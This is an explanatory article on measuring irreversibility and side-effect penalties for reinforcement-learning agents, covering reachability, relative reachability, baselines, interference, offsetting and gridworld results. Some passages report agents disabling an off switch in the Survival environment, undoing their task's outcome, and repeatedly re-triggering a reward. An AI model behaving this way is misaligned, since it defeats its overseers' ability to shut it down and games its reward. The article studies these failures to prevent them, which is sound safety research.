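# Measuring whether an agent's actions are irreversible: comparing states across policies, and the cost of computing it

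## Agents, policies and what makes a state irreversible

An artificial agent's action is irreversible if nothing the agent can do afterwards restores the earlier situation. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), automated planning and AI safety have tried to express irreversibility as a number that can be used in the agent's training, or in a rule about when the agent must stop and ask a person. This is difficult because whether an agent can get back depends on how it behaves later, and it might behave in many ways. For example, a jar moved from a shelf to a table returns to the shelf if the agent puts it there, but not if the agent leaves it alone or knocks it to the floor.

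### States, actions and policies

The usual model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid whose "move east" action normally takes it one square east but sometimes, when a navigation component fails, takes it one square north instead. The next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if the past matters, the designer has to include it in the state.

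Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number the agent receives at each step, and a discount factor g between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by g. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) treats discounting as a risk of stopping, where the process moves to an "end" state at each step with probability 1 − g, or one in ten when g = 0.9.

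A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a random policy draws the action from a probability distribution. Policies can also depend on the whole history; those that depend only on the current state are called memoryless. The probability that the agent returns to an earlier state is defined only once the policy is fixed, because what happens then depends only on chance.

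Take a jar with three states and these rules, in which every action has a certain outcome:

| State of the jar | Action and next state |
|---|---|
| On the shelf | stay: shelf; carry: table; drop: broken |
| On the table | stay: table; put back: shelf; drop: broken |
| Broken | all three actions: broken |

Suppose the jar is on the table. A policy that puts it back returns it to the shelf with probability 1, while a policy that always stays, or one that drops the jar, returns it with probability 0. The best policy therefore has value 1 and the worst has value 0. In any finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy attains the highest probability of reaching a target and another attains the lowest, as *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) sets out.

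### Why designers want to measure it

A designer who writes a reward for one task leaves out nearly everything else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the electrical sockets, the walls and things nobody thought of would need penalties too. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the others, so an optimiser will cause major disruption to them for a tiny gain on the task. The test suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a puzzle based on this problem, in which the agent earns reward for reaching a goal square and a box blocks the way. If the agent takes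 the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never move it out again.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with limited resources in which a person cares about several attributes of the state but the agent's reward covers only some of them. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions under which endless optimisation of any such reward drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Their theorem is about incomplete rewards in general, not reversibility, but reversibility matters in practice because someone who notices the omission later can still repair whatever the agent left repairable. Measuring irreversibility also does not require a list of everything the person cares about.

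Irreversibility is only a rough proxy for harm. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out that breaking eggs for an omelette is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the cook wants the eggs broken. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead of forbidding irreversible actions. The large reward for the omelette can then outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Irreversibility also misses some harms, since an agent can do a lot of damage with changes that it could in principle reverse.

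Agents that learn by trial and error have a more immediate need for the measurement, because most exploration methods assume that the agent can reach any state from any other under a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel, who point this out, describe the assumption informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". It fails for a robot helicopter that cannot recover from a crash. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails by training a simulated robot arm to reposition objects on a table and moving the target positions closer and closer to the edge. Without resets between attempts, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. With resets, it stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero without resets when they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, although objects left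 the table as often as before. The shelf comparison is the most convincing because it changes only whether the arm can recover the object.

### Best-policy reachability

The standard way to turn "can get back" into a number takes the most favourable policy. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x;y) = max over policies of E[g^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the policy, and E is the average over chance. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and g^N counts as 0. The value is 1 when x and y are the same state, g³ when a sure route takes three steps, and 0 when there is no route at all. Relative reachability, a measure of side effects, compares these values across all target states.

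Nobody has to search through the policies one by one, because the best route consists of a best first action followed by the best route from wherever that action leads. This gives a recursive equation:

R(y;y) = 1

R(x;y) = g · max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z;y), for x ≠ y,

where the sum runs over the possible next states z and p(z | x, a) is the probability of landing in z. For the jar on the table with the shelf as target and g = 0.9, putting it back is worth 0.9 × 1, dropping it is worth 0.9 × 0, and staying is worth 0.9 times the very value in question, which can never be the largest of the three. So R(table; shelf) = 0.9. For the broken jar all three actions give R = 0.9 × R, and only 0 satisfies that. The full set of values, with the undiscounted ones in brackets, is:

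| From | to shelf | to table | to broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 (1) | 0.9 (1) | 0.9 (1) |
| Table | 0.9 (1) | 1 (1) | 0.9 (1) |
| Broken | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |

In the undiscounted version, R(x;y) is the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent eventually arrives, meaning that N is finite. This is also the limit of the discounted version as g approaches 1. Under a fixed policy, g^N tends to 1 on any run where the agent arrives, because N is finite, and is 0 for every g below 1 on any run where it never does. The average over runs therefore tends to the probability of arriving. Krakovna and colleagues extend the argument to the maximum over policies, where the best policy may change with g.

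Discounting can change which return policy counts as best, and the effect on verdicts about irreversibility can be large. Suppose an agent has two ways home, a one-step shortcut that works nine times in ten and otherwise ends in disaster, and a five-step route that always works. Without discounting, the long route is best, with value 1 against 0.9. With a discount factor g of 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the long route 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the shortcut counts as best despite the risk of disaster. The long route is best only if g exceeds roughly 0.974.

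The undiscounted recursion can also have more than one solution. With g = 1, the equation for the broken jar is R = R, which 0.7 satisfies as well as the correct value, 0. Setting the value to 0 by hand in states from which recovery is impossible does not always solve the problem. Suppose a jar is slippery, so that each time the agent tries to put it back on the shelf, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and breaks the jar with probability 0.1. Because the agent may also stay, the equation for the table is v = max(v, 0.9), and every number from 0.9 to 1 solves it. Brázdil and colleagues note that the true value is the smallest solution, which here is 0.9. They attribute the extra solutions to sets of states in which the system can remain forever, and "stay" creates such a set.

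### Irreversible actions, unreachable states, absorbing states

In the jar example, dropping the jar is an irreversible action, the shelf is unreachable from the broken state, and the broken state is absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of it. In other cases, some of these properties can hold without the others, and researchers do not use the terms uniformly.

A state y is unreachable from a state x when the undiscounted R(x;y) is 0. The order matters, since the agent can get from the shelf state to the broken state but not back. An absorbing state is one the agent cannot leave, so its definition doesn't involve a second state. If the agent has a broom and can sweep the pieces into a bin, the broken state is no longer absorbing, but the shelf state is still unreachable from it. Shaik and Venkataraman use "absorbing" more broadly, for any state from which no sequence of actions leads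 back to the starting states, which would still include the broken state. An agent that keeps running at least some minimum risk of entering such a state will eventually enter one. If the risk is 1% per step, its chance of having avoided this after 500 steps is below 1%.

Whether an action is irreversible depends on the state in which the agent takes it, and actions with several possible outcomes need a further rule. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action irreversible if, in every state where it applies, no policy makes a return to that state possible from all of the action's outcomes. If even one outcome allows no return, the action does not count as reversible in that state. Putting back the slippery jar is irreversible under this definition, although nine times in ten the agent could carry the jar to the table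 again.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as irreversible if it lies outside the connected part of the MDP that contains the initial states, as when a robot arm has pushed an object off its table. If the arm can still roll the object back and forth on the floor, each push is a reversible action between two irreversible states. Unless someone intervenes, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once in a record of T steps. The paper uses a binary search to find that change, so the number of questions to a human grows as log T instead of T.

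### Four things to fix in a claim of irreversibility

The statement "the agent cannot undo this" is true or false only once we specify which policies count, how likely a return to the earlier state must be, how much time or other resources it may take, and which states count as a successful return.

The result depends heavily on which policy is used. For the jar on the table, the best policy gives 1 and the worst gives 0. The worst-policy reading is of little use here because the agent may always stay put, so the worst probability of getting from any state to a different one is 0, and everything would count as irreversible. The best-policy reading tends to overstate reversibility. As Alexander Turner pointed out in a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), a thief "could" easily return a stolen television, but that does not mean the owner can get him to do it.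 Averages over policies fall between the two extremes. It also matters whose actions the policies include, since the arm cannot reach the object on the floor but a human supervisor could quickly pick it up. A designer cannot avoid choosing between policies by labelling individual actions as safe. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an MDP in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state, but one keeps a way home with probability at least 0.8 and the other ends in a sink with certainty.

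The required probability varies between papers. Xie and colleagues count two states as connected if some policy has any non-zero chance of getting from one to the other. Moldovan and Abbeel's ergodicity requires probability 1. They consider this too strict for most real environments, so they let the user choose a safety level, which is the minimum probability with which the agent must be able to get home if someone recalls it. The slippery jar on the table meets Xie and colleagues' condition but not ergodicity, and it meets a safety level of 0.8 but not 0.95.

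There are several ways to limit the time and effort allowed for recovery. Brázdil and colleagues define reachability within k steps, and Shaik and Venkataraman's dataset records the smallest number of steps a recovery takes. Discounting is a softer limit, but it combines delay and risk in one number, so a reader can't tell them apart from that number alone. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, the ordinary jar on the table has a reachability of 0.9, because putting it back is certain to work but takes one step. The slippery jar has the same reachability without discounting, because it breaks one time in ten.

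Reversibility can be measured by assigning an explicit cost to each action needed to return to an earlier state. Canonaco and colleagues describe a shopping agent that has placed an order and wants to be back at a full cart. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item and adds it again, at a cost of 1 per action. If the item has shipped, returning it costs 10, which brings the total to 12. A budget must therefore be at least 12 to cover both cases. Even 12 may not be enough, because the item may become unavailable while the agent is adding it, which sends the agent back to searching, and there is no limit to how often this can happen. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents can revise work in progress, defines an action as irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if the compensation is prohibitively expensive.

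Whether an action counts as irreversible can depend solely on which states are treated as the same. In the box puzzle, the agent can push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so Krakovna and colleagues classify even this careful move as irreversible. The move would be reversible if the state description recorded only the box. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies the actions of AI agents by how well someone can recover from them, gives a more realistic example in which people who have read a public message may still know what it said after the author deletes it.

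Changing the policy alone can therefore change carrying the jar from reversible to irreversible. Dropping the jar is irreversible under every policy, because no policy has a positive probability of restoring it, however long it runs and whatever resources it uses. The drop would be reversible only under a looser standard of sameness that accepts an identical new jar on the shelf, and only if the agent had a way to fetch one.

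## Comparing everything reachable from two states

The simplest penalty for irreversible actions that a designer can subtract from the agent's reward is unreachability,

u = 1 − R(current; baseline),

where R is the best-policy reachability and the baseline is the state with which the designer compares the agent's current one. At each step the agent then receives r − βu, where r is the reward for its task and β is the weight of the penalty. Take the jar on its shelf as the baseline. Without discounting, u is 0 while the jar is on the table, because the agent can put it back, and 1 once the jar is broken. With g = 0.9, the table costs 0.1 and the broken jar still costs 1.

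Because u can never go above 1, it does not penalize further damage once the baseline is unreachable. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases and the baseline is the room with all of them intact. Breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable, so u rises to 1. Breaking the other ninety-nine leaves u at 1, so the agent has no reason to spare them. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect". It matters most when the task requires something irreversible. A robot making an omelette incurs the full penalty when it breaks the first egg, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that setting the kitchen on fire would score no worse than breaking that egg.

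### Counting the states an action cuts off

Unreachability tests the way back to a single state. Krakovna and colleagues replaced that single target with every state in the environment and defined relative reachability as

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ over states s of max(R(b;s) − R(x;s), 0),

where x is the current state, b is the baseline and |S| is the number of states. Each term measures how much harder it is to reach s from x than from b, and the maximum turns the term into 0 when s is no harder to reach. In a deterministic environment without discounting, every R is either 0 or 1, so d is simply the share of states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can't reach from where it is.

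With the shelf as the baseline, the undiscounted calculation for the jar is:

| Target state | From shelf | From table | Loss on the table | From broken | Loss when broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | | 2/3 |

Moving the jar to the table therefore has a penalty of 0, and breaking it has a penalty of 2/3. The second penalty is below 1 because the agent can always reach the state it is already in, so at least one term in the sum is 0. Discounting adds a small penalty for changes that the agent could reverse. With g = 0.9, moving the jar to the table gives d = 0.1/3, or about 0.03, because returning it to the shelf takes one step. Breaking the jar gives d = (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63.

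The measure now grows with the damage. A room with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the intact room. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach two, so d = 1/2, as Krakovna and colleagues calculate. After it breaks the second as well, it can reach only one, so d = 3/4.

The penalty grows very unevenly, though. With many independent vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2^k. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25, and the tenth less than 0.001. The penalty for breaking all hundred is just under twice the penalty for breaking one. An agent whose task forces it to break several vases is again left with almost no reason to spare the rest, unless β is so large that the penalty would have deterred it from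 breaking the first few. Relative reachability ranks the outcomes correctly, but its penalties are far from proportional to the number of broken vases. Weights on particular states could correct this, if someone supplies them.

The formula also compares reachability state by state before averaging, so gains in one state can't cancel losses in another. Suppose the second vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, and the agent saves it but breaks the first. Either way, one vase is broken and two states remain reachable. A penalty based on the total number of reachable states would therefore be 0. The relative reachability penalty is 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the second vase is broken. The same problem affects empowerment, which measures an agent's control over its environment as the maximum mutual information between its actions and the future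 state. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, put a vase in its place to be destroyed, and keep the same empowerment.

The max(·, 0) in the formula is a choice, which the researchers call truncation. The alternative is the absolute difference, |R(b;s) − R(x;s)|, which penalizes the agent for making states either easier or harder to reach. In the example of the swapped vases, using the absolute difference doubles the penalty to 1/2. Penalizing new options seems perverse if the aim is to prevent damage, but the choice affects whether an agent lets people switch it off.

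### Three baselines, and the incentive to interfere

The starting state was a natural baseline for the jar, since nothing happened unless the agent did it. In most environments, other things change too. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a person eating sushi while an agent works nearby on something unrelated. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't return to any state where the sushi exists. This is a loss of reachability compared with the starting state, and the agent can avoid the resulting penalty by taking the sushi away before the person eats it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

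The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that state the person has also eaten the sushi, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. The drawback is that this state has to be predicted, whereas the starting state only has to be recorded.

Interference was at first only an intuition illustrated by examples, but Krakovna and colleagues defined it in their 2020 paper. Their definition removes the task reward and leaves only the reward or penalty for side effects. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, which represents what happens by default.

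Their simplest example has two states. By default the environment passes from the first to the second and cannot return, but the agent can hold it in the first. Suppose the agent is rewarded for being able to reach possible future goals, with no baseline. It earns more reward by holding the environment in the first state whenever F1 > (1 − g)F2, where F1 and F2 are the probabilities that a future task will require the first or the second state, and g is the discount factor. With g = 0.9, the agent interferes in this way unless the second state is at least ten times as likely as the first to be needed.

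Imagining a second agent that starts each future task from the baseline state removes the incentive to interfere. The real agent gets credit for a goal only once both agents have reached it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one n′, the credit is g^max(n, n′), which is the smaller of g^n and g^n′. The real agent can therefore never get more than g^n′, the credit it would get by following the baseline policy, so it gains nothing by interfering. The credit falls short of g^n′ by max(g^n′ − g^n, 0), which is the term in the discounted relative reachability formula. Because the agent can't influence a baseline that runs from the start, earning the credit is equivalent to avoiding the relative reachability penalty.

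The proof covers only deterministic environments. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk into the room and knock over a vase. The agent should not stop the person if that happens, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. Comparing the outcome with an average over the two possibilities would be wrong in both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing the random events and comparing the agent's actions with inaction under the same events. That works in a simulator, where the programmer controls the random seed, but they don't know how to do it elsewhere.

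A third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its most recent action. If the agent drops the jar, the penalty is 2/3 at that step. At the next step the penalty is 0, because the jar would be broken whether or not the agent acted. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the penalty would remain 2/3 at every step until the end. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise version to avoid this repeated penalty and to ensure that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty.

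Updating the baseline at every step leaves some delayed damage unpenalized. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, it can still take the vase off, so nothing has become unreachable yet. When the vase falls off the end several steps later, the agent is doing nothing, so its actual state matches the baseline and the penalty is 0. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. The designer compares a rollout from the current state with one from the baseline state. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the rollout from the current state and survives in the one from the baseline state, so the agent is penalized for the break at that step. In the 2020 paper, the example is a vase dropped from a high-rise building.

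### Offsetting: when the agent should not go back

Returning to the baseline can be undesirable. If the agent's task is to prevent something, the baseline is the outcome it was supposed to prevent.

Suppose the jar is already slipping off the shelf and will break unless the agent catches it, and the agent earns a single reward for setting it on the table. The inaction baseline is now the broken jar. For simplicity, count only the usual three states, with g = 0.9. The broken state has a reachability of 1 from the baseline and 0.9 from the table, since the agent would need one step to break the jar. The other two states are easier to reach from the table, so they add nothing to the truncated penalty. The penalty is therefore (1 − 0.9)/3, about 0.033, at every step for which the jar survives. After collecting its reward, the agent can bring the penalty down to 0 by dropping the jar. Over ten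 further steps, this lowers its total penalty by about a third of β.

This is offsetting, in which the agent undoes the intended result of its task to return to the baseline. Krakovna describes the same sequence in an example where the agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, and then breaks the vase.

The strength of the incentive depends on the measure. The undiscounted, truncated version creates no incentive, because an agent holding an intact jar can still reach the broken state with probability 1. With absolute differences, the penalty for an intact jar is 2/3 per step, the same as for a broken jar when the shelf is the baseline. Simple distances between states have this defect in general. The distance between an intact jar and a broken one is the same in both directions, so an agent is penalized as much for preventing a breakage as for causing one.

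The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because once the rescued jar is on the table, doing nothing at the next step means leaving it there, so dropping it would incur its own penalty.

### The gridworld tests

In the 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested these combinations by training tabular Q-learning agents with 20 random seeds. Such agents keep a separate value estimate for every action in every state. The experiments varied the baseline, the measure, the discounting (g = 0.99 or none) and whether differences were truncated or absolute. One measure was attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue various reward functions instead of which states it could reach.

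Three small grid environments each test for a different failure. In Sushi, a belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, and the agent has an unrelated goal, so moving the dish is interference. In Vase, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off, so putting it back afterwards is offsetting. Box comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, and the safe move is to push the box to the right instead of into the corner. The agent can't restore the starting state after either move, so an agent that ignores the size of an irreversible effect will take the shorter route, which pushes the box into the corner.

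A 2019 post on DeepMind's safety research blog, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, gives the outcomes for the combinations:

| Measure and baseline | Sushi: interference? | Vase: offsetting? | Box: stuck in corner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | no | no | yes |
| Unreachability, inaction | no | only if discounted | yes |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | no | no | yes |
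| Relative reachability, starting state | yes | no | no |
| Relative reachability, inaction | no | if discounted, or with absolute differences | no |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | no | no | no |

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all three failures in every variant. With the ordinary inaction baseline, only the undiscounted, truncated variant avoided all three. Attainable utility also avoided them with the stepwise baseline. The wrong baseline causes interference and offsetting, although a suitable measure can sometimes prevent them. The stuck box failure comes from the measure alone, so changing the baseline does not fix it.

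Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test by accident. It rewards keeping the starting state within reach, so it should have made the agent take the sushi. But the belt moves on after every action, so the agent can never recover the starting arrangement. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum and acts as a penalty for moving. Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

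In the Box experiment from the first version of the paper, the agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move, so the shortcut was worth 45, only 2 points more than the safe route. The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, which took off another 10 for a box in the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the safe route at every β they tried between 0.05 and 2. A simple distance penalty, based on the positions of the agent and the box, failed at every weight. After pushing the box to the right, the agent would have needed four moves to get round to the other side and push it back, and in four moves it could reach the goal instead.

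A wide range of β worked, which is encouraging, but this result comes from one tiny environment. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to act usefully. She conceded that a designer might miss the range in which the agent both does its task and avoids side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight in attainable utility with one that adjusts during operation, and derives formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

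Later experiments support the result about magnitude. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues added a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which boxes are in the way of coins. The coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task requires irreversible actions. With two boxes, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start caused two side effects per episode, the same number as an agent without that reward. An agent using the future-task reward caused none, with or without a baseline. In Sushi, the future-task agent interfered once per episode without the baseline and never interfered with it.

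The fourth environment of the 2019 tests, called Survival, contains an off switch that ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables it. Under the inaction baseline, agents with the truncated penalty disabled the switch, while agents with the absolute penalty left it alone. An agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach almost nothing, so disabling the switch gives it many more options than the baseline. The truncated penalty counts only losses and ignores this gain. The absolute penalty counts gains too, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

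So a measure built to protect the options in an environment can still let the agent protect its own options. Absolute differences have drawbacks too, because they produce offsetting with the inaction baseline and, as *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* acknowledges, can hinder useful changes. The stepwise baseline with absolute differences was the only setting of relative reachability that did not fail in any of the four environments. A separate study of the same design choices, done for the attainable utility paper, gave similar results except for the starting-state baseline in Survival. This agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about other environments, since the researchers built Sushi and Vase to expose failures they had already thought of.

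### When undoing is part of doing the job properly

The stepwise baseline looked best after these tests. Krakovna and colleagues changed their minds in their 2020 paper, because a person would want the agent to do some offsetting.

Their example is an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should therefore close the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because doing nothing from then on leads to a broken vase. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so walking away adds no penalty, and closing the door does not cancel the earlier one. Since closing the door takes an extra step, the agent leaves it open.

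The ordinary inaction baseline handles this correctly. If the agent had never acted, it would still be at home with the door shut and the vase intact, so it is penalized for a broken vase for as long as the comparison lasts. Closing the door is offsetting because the agent reverses its own earlier action. It differs from the case of the dropped jar because opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, while keeping the jar intact was the goal of the task.

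No baseline can distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose allowing offsetting and relying on the task reward to prevent the harmful kind. The Vase agent earned its reward for taking the vase off the belt, so it could break the vase afterwards and keep the reward. If it earned a reward in every state where the vase is intact, it would lose all later rewards by breaking it. For the rescued jar with g = 0.9, any reward above 0.033β per step would be enough to prevent harmful offsetting with the truncated penalty, while absolute differences would require more than 0.67β.

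The original Vase reward had a second flaw, which supports their diagnosis. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in her first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again to collect more reward. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back. Rewarding the agent for the vase being intact would also have removed the incentive to do this.

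Rewarding the finished state is easy for a vase and much harder for open-ended tasks. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the case of an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, which is the reason for wanting a cure. But these consequences are also a large and growing difference from a world in which the system did nothing, and the system could reduce that difference by making its cure unusable. A designer can't list all the good consequences in the reward. Krakovna agreed that this was an open problem. She mentioned possibly resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, so that the result becomes part of the new default, but she called that "a bit hacky".

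### Whether doing nothing is a sensible comparison

Every version of the inaction baseline assumes that "doing nothing" has a definite meaning and leads to an informative state. Krakovna and colleagues raise an objection to their own method with the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any moment, the car leaves the road and crashes. The stepwise baseline is therefore a crashed car, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee all over the seats, because the crash would have spilt it too. They suggest that a policy which keeps following the road would give a better comparison. But writing that policy requires knowing that the task is driving, and the measure was meant to work without knowing the task.

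A bad outcome can still be a good baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baseline used in work on side effects, which is a reference point for measuring impact, from the reference values that other researchers use to judge how well an agent performs. If a person would break a vase by default, that default is a good baseline because it keeps the agent from being blamed for the breakage. The objection applies to the crash baseline because the crash would result from the agent letting go of a car it is already driving, and would remove nearly all the options that the agent's other actions could affect.

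Starting the comparison at the beginning of the journey avoids the crash, because a car that nobody has started stays in the garage. But as Krakovna pointed out on AXRP, when an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never did anything drifts further and further from the actual one, so the comparison becomes less relevant to the agent's present situation. It is also unclear what the agent would be doing in that world. Armstrong and Levinstein, who introduced the comparison in 2017, had in mind a world in which nobody ever deployed the agent. Later work mostly assumes an agent that is present and takes a "no action" option at every step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that the two can differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, people have to walk around a robot that is standing motionless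 in a corridor.

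## Averaging over policies instead of taking the best one

Relative reachability, like unreachability, relies on R, the reachability under the best policy. That policy may be one the agent would never find or nobody would bother to follow. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) mentions kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. If an environment contains the repair materials and its states record only whether a vase is whole, then some policy restores a broken vase, and the breakage counts as reversible under R. Almost every agent that breaks a vase will still leave it in pieces, so the existence of a policy that can undo a change is weak evidence that the change will be undone.

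*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's "degree of reversibility" as the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent later revisits the state in which it acted. It also defines this probability for one fixed policy, because it is useful to know how reversible an action is given how the agent actually behaves. Shaik and Venkataraman combine both approaches. Their definition of an absorbing state considers every possible sequence of actions, but the risk of entering one depends on the agent's current policy.

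A designer who knows the agent's later policy can use that policy directly. Nobody knows it before training, so an average over many policies is an obvious substitute.

### Two averages and their values for the jar

The step-random average, Q(x;y), is the probability of ever reaching y from x when the agent draws a fresh action at every step, with equal chances for all available actions. *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) uses the name "diffusion policy" for this behavior. Averaging the transition probabilities over the actions turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, in which nobody chooses anything and only chance is left. For the jar on the table with the shelf as target,

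Q = 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · Q + 1/3 · 0,

where the terms stand for putting the jar back, staying and dropping it. The solution is Q = 1/2. Staying only postpones the outcome, and when the agent finally does something else, it is as likely to put the jar back as to drop it.

The fixed-policy average, F(x;y), is the probability of reaching y from x when the agent picks one deterministic policy uniformly at random at the start and keeps it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) writes the set of deterministic policies as A^S. The jar example has three states with three actions in each, so this set has 3³ = 27 members. When the jar is on the table, nine of these policies put it back on the shelf, nine leave it there forever and nine drop it, so F(table; shelf) is 9/27 = 1/3.

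The averages differ because a fixed policy has to repeat its choice whenever it returns to a state. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that if a policy instead has a separate random choice for every state at every time step, drawing all the choices in advance gives the same expected reward as drawing each one when it comes up. So Q and F are equal if the agent can't revisit a state before it either reaches the target or loses the chance to.

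When revisits are possible, the gap can be large. Without the "drop" action, the agent on the table can only stay or put the jar back. The step-random agent then eventually returns the jar with probability 1, while half of the fixed policies never do. In any finite environment where every state can be reached from every other, random wandering eventually visits every state, so Q is 1 everywhere and equals undiscounted R, however long the wandering takes. Q is lower than R only where the agent can do something irreversible on the way.

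### The penalty with averages in it

Either average can replace R in the relative reachability formula. The values for the jar are:

| Target state | Q from shelf | Q from table | Q from broken | F from shelf | F from table | F from broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Table | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1 |

The step-random agent always breaks the jar in the end, because a drop comes up sooner or later. A fixed policy starting from the shelf breaks it by dropping it there, with probability 1/3, or by carrying it to the table and dropping it there, with probability 1/3 · 1/3. Together that makes 4/9. With the shelf as the baseline, the penalties are:

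| Reachability used | Jar on the table | Jar broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, undiscounted | 0 | 2/3 |
| Step-random average | (1/2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/6 | (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/2 |
| Fixed-policy average | (2/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/9 | (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 4/9 |

All three versions penalize smashing the jar more than carrying it to the table, but the two averages separate the actions less clearly. Carrying the jar has no penalty under the best policy. Its penalty is a third of the penalty for smashing the jar under the step-random average, and half under the fixed-policy average.

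Averaging lowers the penalty for breaking the jar because an agent that acts at random was unlikely to use the table anyway, so it loses less when the jar breaks. It raises the penalty for carrying the jar because the agent gives up a state it was certain to be in for one from which it may not return. This increase does not reflect any danger to the jar, which is as likely to end up broken from the table as from the shelf. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to leave things where they are even when moving them is harmless. Discounting has a similar effect on R, but the designer can make that effect as small as she likes by moving g towards 1.

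### Dependence on the list of actions

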